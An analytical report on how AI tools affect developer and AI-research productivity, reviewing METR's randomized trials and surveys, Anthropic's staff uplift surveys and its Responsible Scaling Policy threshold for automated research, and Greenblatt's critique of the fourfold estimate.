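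The match is probably a coincidence. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI-generated code can be wordy and some files are generated automatically. According to Newman, the researchers looked through the submitted code and found only a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work had caused the slowdown. Still, defining tasks in advance doesn't completely determine what people produce, and an exit question that specified the same finished result would have removed the ambiguity.

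### Early-2025 tools and a longer-lasting error

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is not a reliable estimate of how AI affects programmers now. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March of that year, before Claude 4 Opus came out. Newman notes that none of them had adopted Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, agents that were then very new. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it could not determine how much more from its repeat of the trial with newer tools.

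In an article on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) explains that it considered a title for its main chart about developers overestimating their speedup. It chose the slowdown instead because that was a real, measured effect that should be reported clearly. But it had always thought that the evidence for the overestimate was stronger, and that the overestimate would probably apply more widely than the 19% slowdown.

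The arithmetic supports the first of those claims. At the lower end of the confidence interval, AI made almost no difference to the developers' time, yet they believed it had saved them 20%. Across the whole interval, they overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.7. That range treats the average of their answers as exact, though it comes from 16 people. Newman points out that these developers may also have been better judges than most, because the trial made them pay attention to how they spent their time.

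It is less certain how widely the gap applies. Better tools won't by themselves help developers judge how long a task would have taken without them, so there is reason to expect errors to continue, although their size and direction could change. If METR's developers had kept estimating a 1.25x speedup while their tools improved, the estimate would at some point have become correct, even if they were no better at judging their own speed. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial underestimated their speedup, so dividing everyone's estimates by 1.5 would make some of them less accurate.

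## METR's late-2025 trial: developers unwilling to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began repeating its trial with newer tools and more developers. Six months later it had data on more than 800 tasks but judged the data an unreliable guide to how much AI was speeding developers up. The main reason, according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, was that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

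### What METR measured

METR used much the same design as in its early-2025 trial, randomly deciding for each task whether developers could use AI. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited another 47. According to METR (2026), the developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. During 2025, many open-source developers had also started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR paid developers $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

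| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR calls the second result a "speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18% less time, although it sounds like a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that some posts online presented this figure as the trial's finding of an 18% productivity boost. That figure covers only ten people, and the intervals for both late-2025 results include zero.

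The returning developers' saving is close to the 20% that the original group had wrongly believed they were getting. The data are better evidence of a change since early 2025 than of any particular speedup. A rough calculation from the intervals, treating the results as independent, suggests that chance alone would seldom produce differences this large between the first trial and either late-2025 group. But the people and projects also changed. The first result averages all 16 original developers, so some of the apparent improvement could come from which ten returned. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) claims more than the intervals support when it says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", though it adds that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

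### Missing developers and withheld tasks

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose themselves. One original participant was torn between wanting to help update the result and enjoying AI too much to give it up. The trial therefore lacked many of the people who expected the most from AI.

Of theSurveyed developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR they were not submitting certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR doesn't know what share of tasks they withheld. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

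A study can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. She submits eight, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and withholds two, on which it would save 80%. With AI, the eight submitted tasks take 461 minutes and the other two take 24, so all ten take 485 minutes instead of 600. AI saves her about 19% of her time, but researchers who see only the submitted tasks will measure 4%.

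In general,

true saving = (1 − w)·s + w·h

where w is the withheld share of the work, counted in hours without AI, s is the saving on submitted tasks, and h is the saving on withheld ones. With s at 4%, the true saving would be:

| Share of work withheld | Withheld tasks shrink by 20% | by 50% | by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| 40% | 10.4% | 22.4% | 34.4% |

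METR measured neither w nor h, so its data are compatible with any of these figures. It believes the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for judging how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Very long tasks make the answer even less certain. If the developer in the example had withheld a single job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, her true saving would be 65%. But the job may be a "Cadillac task" that she would never have done by hand, in which case much of that saving is time she would not have spent anyway.

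METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true effect. That depends on whether developers withheld the tasks that AI speeds up most or only the ones they believed it does. Their reluctance to work without AI doesn't show which tasks they withheld, because 69% of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down. If the withheld tasks were a fifth of the work and AI would have made them take 20% longer, the true effect in the example would be a slowdown of nearly 1%.

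The lower pay makes it harder to tell how much of the rise in refusals between the two trials came from developers valuing AI more. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause but that the pay cut contributed. METR paid by the hour, so at $50 an hour a developer would have earned $1,000 for doing the 20-hour job by hand and $100 for doing it with AI. The extra $900 evidently didn't seem worth 18 more hours of tedious work to the developer who avoided such jobs. At $150 an hour, the difference would have been $2,700, and more developers might have accepted the risk of having to do the job by hand.

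### Unfinished tasks and overlapping ones

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, the few unfinished tasks were split almost evenly between tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't. If people abandon the no-AI tasks that prove harder than they expected, the ones that went well remain, and working without AI looks faster than it is, which would also make the measured speedup too small.

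Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose a programmer has two tasks that would each take an hour by hand. She gives each to an agent, moves back and forth between them, and finishes both after an hour. If she logs an hour for each, AI appears to have saved no time, but if she divides the hour between them, AI appears to have doubled her speed. Both are honest ways to log the time, and a survey respondent who works this way has the same difficulty when asked how much faster AI makes a typical task.

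METR considered these problems, and two others, less severe than the missing people and tasks. Some developers chose different kinds of work when they had agents, so time saved within the trial may not match the gain in value. Some also said that the finished work differed between conditions, for example in code quality or the amount of documentation and tests. The recorded times understate AI's benefit if developers did more with it, and overstate the benefit if the code was worse.

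### Whether forecasts identify the right tasks

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD used METR's published data to test whether developers' advance forecasts identified the tasks that AI would speed up. TFD found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, about 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

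So the forecasts seem to be somewhat informative, as they were in the first trial, but the evidence here is weaker. TFD first tried the plain difference between the two forecasts, got odd results, and then chose the one-hour threshold partly because higher thresholds seemed to produce larger contrasts. The post gives no confidence intervals. METR's interval for the new developers alone spans 24 percentage points, so a seven-point difference between two groups of tasks could easily be chance.

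The threshold also doesn't separate long tasks from those on which AI helps most. A ten-hour task with an expected saving of 10% qualifies, while a 50-minute task that AI is expected to finish in five minutes does not. Comparing the two forecasts as a ratio would avoid this.

Even if developers ranked the tasks correctly, the savings they forecast were probably too large. A task has to take more than eight hours by hand for a 12% saving to amount to an hour. On a three-hour task, 12% is about 22 minutes, roughly a third of the minimum saving for this group. A developer may therefore be right that AI helps more with one task than another, but still greatly exaggerate how much it helps with either.

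If developers can rank their tasks by how much time AI saves, the tasks they withheld probably have larger savings than the ones they submitted, which supports METR's view that its estimates are too low. But if developers exaggerate the savings, the estimates are too low by less than their accounts suggest. In the ten-task example, if the two withheld tasks had a saving of 12% instead of 80%, the true figure would be 5.6%. The withheld tasks could well be more extreme than any in the data, so 12% may be too low.

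TFD also estimated the effect for each developer and found a saving of 25% for the one whom AI helped most. To test how much selection might matter, TFD assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, and that the missing developers resemble that one. The overall saving then rises to about 20%. TFD doesn't offer this as a best guess, and the assumption that half are missing goes beyond METR's description of a minority. Data from the submitted tasks can't establish the effect on tasks that nobody recorded.

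### Designs that ask less of participants

Each of METR's proposed remedies would reduce one kind of distortion, usually with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept some work without AI. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks. But those who dislike working without AI would have more reason to stay away, and the comparison would be noisier because it would be between different people.

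METR could also give everyone the same task so that developers can't choose which tasks to submit, but this gives up the realism of the original design. METR tried a version of this in its November 2026 pilot, where both groups had AI and only the model differed. Nobody had to work without AI, so developers no longer had that reason to refuse. Researchers could multiply the gains between successive models on the same task, but to get a total uplift they would still need at least one comparison with people working without AI.

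Testing agents on their own avoids recruiting developers, but an agent's score can be a poor guide to how much work it saves a person. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' code submissions that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. Counting every pass as finished work would overlook the time needed to fix or replace those submissions.

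METR also planned to use questionnaires and records of ordinary work, including transcripts of sessions with coding agents. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined several kinds of evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Lorica reports the assessment's main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This estimate is for the whole company's progress, so it can't replace the missing estimate for individual developers.

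Records from many companies allow a comparison without anyone giving up AI for an experiment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 718 firms from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all, assuming that all would otherwise have followed similar trends. They argue that the timing often depended on things like legal approval and security checks, which take longer at some firms. But if firms that were about to grow faster also adopted sooner, the estimates would be too high.

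After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks and projects rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that tasks had become larger, which could have hidden a gain. They attribute the gap between code written and tasks finished to code review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

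### Still no measured gap for coding agents

Chen and Stratton's data come from personnel, coding, task-tracking, calendar and AI-usage records, which don't show how much faster the engineers thought they were. No trial published in 2026 appears to have compared developers' estimates with times measured both with current coding agents and without AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), despite its title, takes its sharpest example from METR's early-2025 trial, which used older tools.

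Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of these tools, notes that self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity and that experiments on developers' own work have been small; the two it cites had 19 and 16 participants. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 developers, but its main result is about how well they understood the code. Those who had AI scored lower, except when they used it for explanations instead of delegating the work.

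Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial reported very high speedups. METR treats these reports with caution because of what happened in its first trial, and its account of the results gives no average to compare with the measured 18% and 4%. For the tasks developers submitted, researchers could use the forecasts in the dataset to calculate how far their expectations differed from the recorded times. There are no recorded times for the tasks developers withheld, which were the ones where they expected AI to help most.

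## Anthropic's staff surveys and the fourfold estimate

Between August 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff at least three times about how much more productive Claude made them. The typical answer rose from 1.5 times as productive to about 4 times. Anthropic takes the fourfold figure seriously, but argues that the research itself is going less than twice as fast.

### From 50% to fourfold in eight months

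| Models in use | People who answered | Uplift they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, August 2025 | 132 | 50% on average (1.5x) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | 30% to 700%, median 100% (2x), mean 152% (2.5x) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | not given in the system card | geometric mean of about 4x |

Anthropic (2025) published the first survey, including its questions, as research on how its engineers work. Staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work and gaining 50% in productivity from it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain. The apparent growth in the productivity gain therefore comes from one survey, and the earlier figure depends on memory.

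For nearly every kind of coding task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Their answers about time were polarised, though. Some people spent much longer on tasks with Claude, often because they had to debug or understand its code.

Staff also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, including interactive dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs. Claude-assisted work was 59% of the total, so this extra work was about 16% of everything they did. If we treat these percentages as shares of output, someone whose output rose from 100 units to 150 produced 24 units that she would otherwise have skipped. If those 24 units were worthless, her gain would be 26% instead of 50%. They were presumably worth something, so the true gain in value would be between 26% and 50%, provided her estimates were accurate.

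Anthropic offers two reasons to trust the estimates. The first is that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day when they adopted Claude Code, which Anthropic considers rough corroboration. But pull requests can multiply without much more work getting finished, as they did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. The second reason is that staff may have learned what to delegate to Claude. The tasks they don't delegate resemble the ones that slowed developers down in METR's early-2025 trial, such as work that depends on unwritten knowledge of a large codebase. Good delegation would increase the real gains without making the estimates accurate. METR's developers were also free to work without AI, and they still overestimated how much it helped.

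The second survey appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a document describing a new model's abilities and safety tests). Only 16 people responded, so a single answer could change the mean substantially. Without the highest answer, 700%, the mean would have been about 115% instead of 152%.

The third result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7. Staff estimated their productivity uplift compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, and the card doesn't give the exact question or the number of respondents. Anthropic released the model internally on February 24, so staff had used it for at most six weeks.

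A geometric mean suits factors because it stops a few very high answers from dominating. Answers of 2x and 8x, for example, have an ordinary mean of 5x and a geometric mean of 4x. The fourfold figure is therefore not comparable with the previous survey's ordinary mean of 2.5x. That survey's median of 2x is a fairer comparison. On that basis, reported uplift doubled from one model to the next within a few months, although different people may have answered the two surveys.

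Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the fourfold estimate as consistent with the company's own experience of the model, but says that another Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the real gain.

### The threshold for AI-driven progress

These figures matter because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace.

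Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. It wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so a company that doubled its progress by hiring more people or buying more computers would not cross the threshold.

Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research abilities by giving models research tasks. A model that failed them was unlikely to be able to accelerate real research. Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all these tasks, as the models just before it had, so the tests can no longer rule out those abilities. Anthropic has had to rely more on benchmark trends and on reports from its own staff, which it describes as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

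Anthropic also combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into a single index. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the faster period. Taken at face value, most of that range would mean that the pace of progress had at least doubled, so Anthropic had to explain why AI was not the cause.

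Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic shared more details with outside reviewers but did not publish them. The interviews are also self-reports, though they are more specific than an overall estimate of uplift. A researcher may well remember who had a particular idea but be less aware of how much faster AI let her test it.

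Anthropic also argued that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would have come from the models that helped build it, and that Mythos Preview's own effect on research would only show up in later models. Greenblatt thinks this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce an even larger one. He considers the flaw fairly minor, and it matters only if the earlier acceleration came from AI, which Anthropic denies.

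### How fourfold uplift becomes less than double the progress

Anthropic concluded that the roughly fourfold productivity uplift in its staff survey made overall progress less than twice as fast. Research also needs computing power, so Anthropic combined the uplift with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. Doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity alone would take an uplift of roughly 40x.

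The card does not give the estimate of how strongly progress depends on output, but a reader can work backwards to an approximate value. Suppose progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power e. If output has to rise 40-fold for progress to double, then

40^e = 2, so e = log 2 / log 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold uplift makes progress 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast. That is comfortably below the threshold.

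As evidence for this, Anthropic cites the first weeks of internal use, when staff credited Mythos Preview with several major independent research contributions. When Anthropic looked into each case, the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full history made it less clear who deserved the credit.

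This is some of the most useful evidence in the card because it compares what staff believed with a later investigation of the same work. It also covers the same few weeks as the survey, so staff may have been similarly enthusiastic when they estimated their uplift. But Anthropic followed up only the positive claims, which it acknowledges is a selection effect. If a company rechecks only the largest claims, they will tend to shrink even if staff are right on average. Some unnoticed contributions might have turned out larger on inspection.

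### Greenblatt's objection

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt complained that the fourfold figure was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research, and that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what it meant. Anthropic had not published the survey question or said how long staff had spent answering it. If the figure meant a fourfold serial labor acceleration, he thought it was very unlikely to be true.

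If he had believed it, his median estimate for a milestone he calls Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would have come from concluding that today's models are closer to the milestone than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

His own guess was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x, and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He believes that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He bases this partly on conversations with employees, so it too relies on self-reports, and those employees may share his way of thinking about the problem. Their answers have an advantage over the survey's because these employees know which quantity he is asking about.

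Greenblatt also disputes Anthropic's arithmetic. The table compares the results of his rough formula, which uses an exponent of 0.55 for labor, to those from the exponent of 0.19 derived above.

| Labor acceleration | Origin of the figure | Overall progress, Greenblatt's formula | Overall progress, exponent of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Greenblatt's guess for Opus 4.5 | 1.10x | 1.05x |
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.18x | 1.09x |
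| 4x | Staff survey, taken literally | 1.75x | 1.30x |
| 5.3x | Doubling, by Greenblatt's formula | 2.0x | 1.37x |
| 40x | Doubling, by Anthropic's estimate | 5.4x | 2.0x |

Under both formulas, a fourfold acceleration is below the threshold, so Greenblatt and Anthropic agree that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but they disagree about the safety margin. By Greenblatt's formula, uplift would need to grow by only another third to reach the threshold. If the typical answer doubled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, another increase of that size would be more than enough. By Anthropic's estimate, uplift would need to double more than three more times.

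The 40x figure is still too high if Greenblatt's exponents are changed. Even with 0.3 for labor, the low end of his range, progress would double at about 21x. He also cites the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which he understands to require about 8x.

Part of the disagreement may come from diminishing returns. As easier discoveries run out, each further advance takes more research. Greenblatt deliberately excludes this effect and estimates how much faster research goes at a given moment. Anthropic mentions diminishing returns when explaining why doubling productivity would fall far short of doubling progress. If Anthropic's estimate includes them, the two calculations measure different things.

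Another possibility, Greenblatt suggests, is that Anthropic does not think of 40x as a real speedup in labor. Anthropic may mean only that progress will double by the time staff answer "40x" in a survey that mostly captures their general impressions. He would find that reasonable, but thinks Anthropic should say so clearly.

### Bottlenecks and other replies

Some readers of the post argued that even if staff were right about their own speedups, bottlenecks could keep research as a whole from speeding up by anything close to 4x. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with four days of coding and analysis and six of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis four times as fast, they take one day, and the cycle shrinks to seven days, a speedup of 1.43x. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the cycle would still take six days, so research would be less than twice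 as fast.

In practice, a company can move staff to whatever is now holding it up, and engineers with spare time can design cheaper experiments or choose them more carefully. One commenter raised this possibility but wondered whether organisations can reorganise quickly enough. Greenblatt's formula assumes a lot of this adaptation, while the ten-day example assumes none. Another commenter accepted the point about bottlenecks but doubted that they were the main reason overall labor acceleration was lower than the survey suggested.

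Bottlenecks may also distort the survey answers. One commenter observed that people who have just received a much better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days but now go quickly. They haven't yet noticed the slower tasks that will take up their time instead. The Mythos Preview survey would be particularly prone to this error because it was held within weeks of the model's release to staff.

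A commenter also suggested correcting the answers for the perception gap in METR's early-2025 trial, which they thought might bring the true figure down to about 1.5x. But METR's developers overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7, still well above Greenblatt's guess. A misjudgement of that size would explain only part of the difference. The rest might come from staff thinking about their present tasks, many of which they would never have done by hand.

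Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower estimate in a podcast interview released on February 13, 2026, around the time of the Opus 4.6 survey. He put the "total factor speed up" from coding models at 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. He did not define the term, and his figure, like the survey responses, is an impression. If he meant the overall pace of AI progress, Greenblatt's formula converts this to a labor acceleration of about 1.45x to 1.6x, somewhat below the survey's median of 2x. If he meant the productivity of the whole staff, the gap is much larger.

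If the fourfold estimate is too high, the true effect on progress is smaller, and Anthropic's conclusion is more likely to be right. But if its surveys are unreliable, Anthropic could not use them to tell when a later model crosses the threshold.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the details of its surveys, state how much it believes the results, and ideally let an outside party run the surveys. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than from a representative sample. Anthropic has since explained more about the survey and how it interprets the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed this.

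### Whether Claude could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic used a different survey question as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It asked the same 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, known internally as an L4, within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarised the result by saying that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

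METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic reached that result. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five didn't. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify their answers, and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

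One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as negative. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

The correction changes little, because the answers were weak evidence even without the error. Someone who thought there was a 45% chance that Claude could replace a junior researcher within three months would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It considered the small sample a less serious problem than the coarse options, but still advised Anthropic to survey more people and report what access respondents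 had to the model and for how long.

The survey's framing may also have led staff to give lower answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a risk level in the version of the policy then in force, and according to its first line, staff's answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they might have felt some pressure to change them. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It recommended neutral wording.

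Answers to the two questions could be biased in opposite directions. An engineer who likes Claude may exaggerate when asked how much more productive it makes her, but understate what the model can do when answering a questionnaire designed to rule out a danger.

Anthropic repeated the replacement question for Mythos Preview with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. For Opus 4.6, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen for Mythos Preview, but it did not hold those discussions.

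Before any follow-up, five of 16 people gave a relatively high answer for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 did so for Mythos Preview. The share changed surprisingly little, given that the typical reported uplift rose from 2x to 4x between the two models. The samples are tiny, and a model can make people much more productive without coming close to replacing them. Respondents named weaknesses in the model that would fit the second explanation, including managing week-long ambiguous tasks, judging what matters to the organisation, and checking its own work.

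In the later system card's answers about Mythos Preview, most staff still did not expect it to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. They thought it would probably manage clearly defined week-long tasks within three months, and were almost evenly split on ambiguous ones. They expected the model to do much more within three months than they thought it could already do. METR had been especially doubtful about such forecasts, which ask people how much better a model they have barely used might perform with improved tools.

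METR also pointed out that AI could cross the threshold without replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become dramatically faster even with people still choosing the direction. A survey about replacement can't rule that out, however carefully Anthropic words it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own tests and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

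### From surveys to internal measurements

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to mid-July, states that AI has made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic was less confident than before that it remained below that threshold. Anthropic removed many of its leading indicators of acceleration from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the removed indicators include new staff surveys.

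Anthropic did publish one measure, CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose real faults that the company's engineers once solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time, and another model grades its diagnosis. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%.

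CoBench does not require people to imagine working without AI, but it measures how well a model finds faults, not how much faster anyone works. Anthropic also still relies on staff opinion when interpreting the results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the earlier Opus 5 on CoBench. Anthropic suggests that this may be a quirk of the test, because its "qualitative sense" is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for such work.

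In the September card, Anthropic also says it now believes the earlier jump in the benchmark index was a one-time gain from Mythos Preview and did not start a lasting acceleration. Later models have improved at about the same rate as models before Mythos Preview, but from a higher starting point. This supports Anthropic's view in April that AI was not yet doubling the pace of progress, though its indicators would be slow to show a very recent change.

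However, AI can provide a large uplift even when the overall rate of progress barely changes. Anthropic describes its use of recent models as a key factor in *maintaining* the current rate. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which compares today's pace with the past, whereas staff asked about uplift compare their present work with the same period without AI. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 70% of its old pace because discoveries had become harder, but with AI it runs at 120%. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, but only 20% faster than it used to be.

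The same card contains METR's most direct comment on the fourfold estimate. After a short assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR wrote that it suspected staff might have overestimated their uplift from Mythos Preview. It also expected Mythos 5.1 to provide more uplift than Mythos Preview. METR had not set out to examine Anthropic's methods and gave no estimate of its own.

METR also drew on employee surveys for its fuller assessment in October, but because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't tell how much they contributed.

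## METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The survey overlapped with METR's review of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. METR's late-2025 trial had lost many of the developers who expected the most from AI because they refused to work without it, but the survey didn't require anyone to give up AI. METR asked the question in four different ways so it could compare each person's answers with one another.

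### Who answered

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, programming with AI for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. About half lived in the United States and a quarter in Europe.

METR recruited respondents mostly through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and the professional networks of its own staff. Its staff also took the survey. METR paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took the survey, while METR's staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. METR warns that people who start and finish such a survey may have thought about the subject more than most, or may use AI in unusual ways.

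Nobody knows which way this selection biases the results. AI enthusiasts had no reason to stay away this time, and they may be more willing than others to spend an hour describing what AI does for them. If so, the survey overstates uplift. But the invitation came from an organisation known for finding that AI slowed programmers down, which may have attracted sceptics.

METR surveyed more people than Anthropic, whose fourfold estimate came from what METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. A larger sample reduces the influence of any one person, but it doesn't correct for any differences between the 2% who replied to an email and those who didn't.

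METR received 359 responses and removed ten. It gave each response points for signs of carelessness or contradiction and dropped those with more than five. The filter was lenient. Someone who said that she would need two months to match last month's work without AI, but that her team would need 20 copies of her, would get two points, too few to be removed. A single problem was enough to remove a response only when its value and speed answers clearly pointed in opposite directions.

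About a third of respondents triggered no flags. By far the most common flag was for answers about working time that added up to 150% or more, even when counting the smallest share each answer allowed. This error doesn't directly concern uplift, but people who can't account for the hours they worked will probably find it even harder to imagine the same work without AI. METR reports that most of its main results hold whether the filter is strict or loose, except for the median speed answer. Very strict filters also raise the forecast for 2027 somewhat.

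### Four ways to ask about the same gain

The survey defines value broadly, as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Speed is only the difference in how long tasks take. METR asked one question about speed and three about value:

| Question | What the respondent estimates | An answer that means 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | how much longer her tasks would take without AI | twice as long |
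| Months | how long she would need without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | 2 months |
| Copies | how many people with her skills and knowledge, but no AI, her team would need to replace her | 2 people |
| Fraction | what fraction of the value she would produce without AI | one half |

The months question is close to Greenblatt's serial labor acceleration, applied to one person, and the copies question to his parallel version. METR expected answers to the copies question to be higher because several people have to divide the work and keep each other informed. A researcher who could match last month's work in two months alone might need three copies of herself to match it in one month.

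The months and fraction answers should be reciprocals. If a worker would produce half as much value in a month without AI as with it, she should need two months without AI to produce the same value. Because of task substitution, the speed answer should be the highest of the four.

This last expectation rests on the theory of uplift that METR published in the same period. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticised the theory's assumptions about how people value different mixes of work. METR's economists accept that they simplified, but reply that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

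### How much the wording mattered

The median speed answer was 3x. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

The same people answered in the same month, so the range in value comes from the questions. The gain at the top of that range is 100%, two and a half times the 40% gain at the bottom. The choice of question would matter a good deal to a company that tracks AI research. By Greenblatt's rough formula, a labor acceleration of 1.4x among its staff would speed up overall AI progress by about 14%, 2x by 31%, and 3x by 55%.

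METR was surprised to find a meaningful discrepancy between the months and fraction answers, which may be the survey's most useful result. If respondents had a settled estimate of their uplift, they would have reported the same gain in both formats. They reported different gains, so at least part of each answer seems to come from how METR asked the question.

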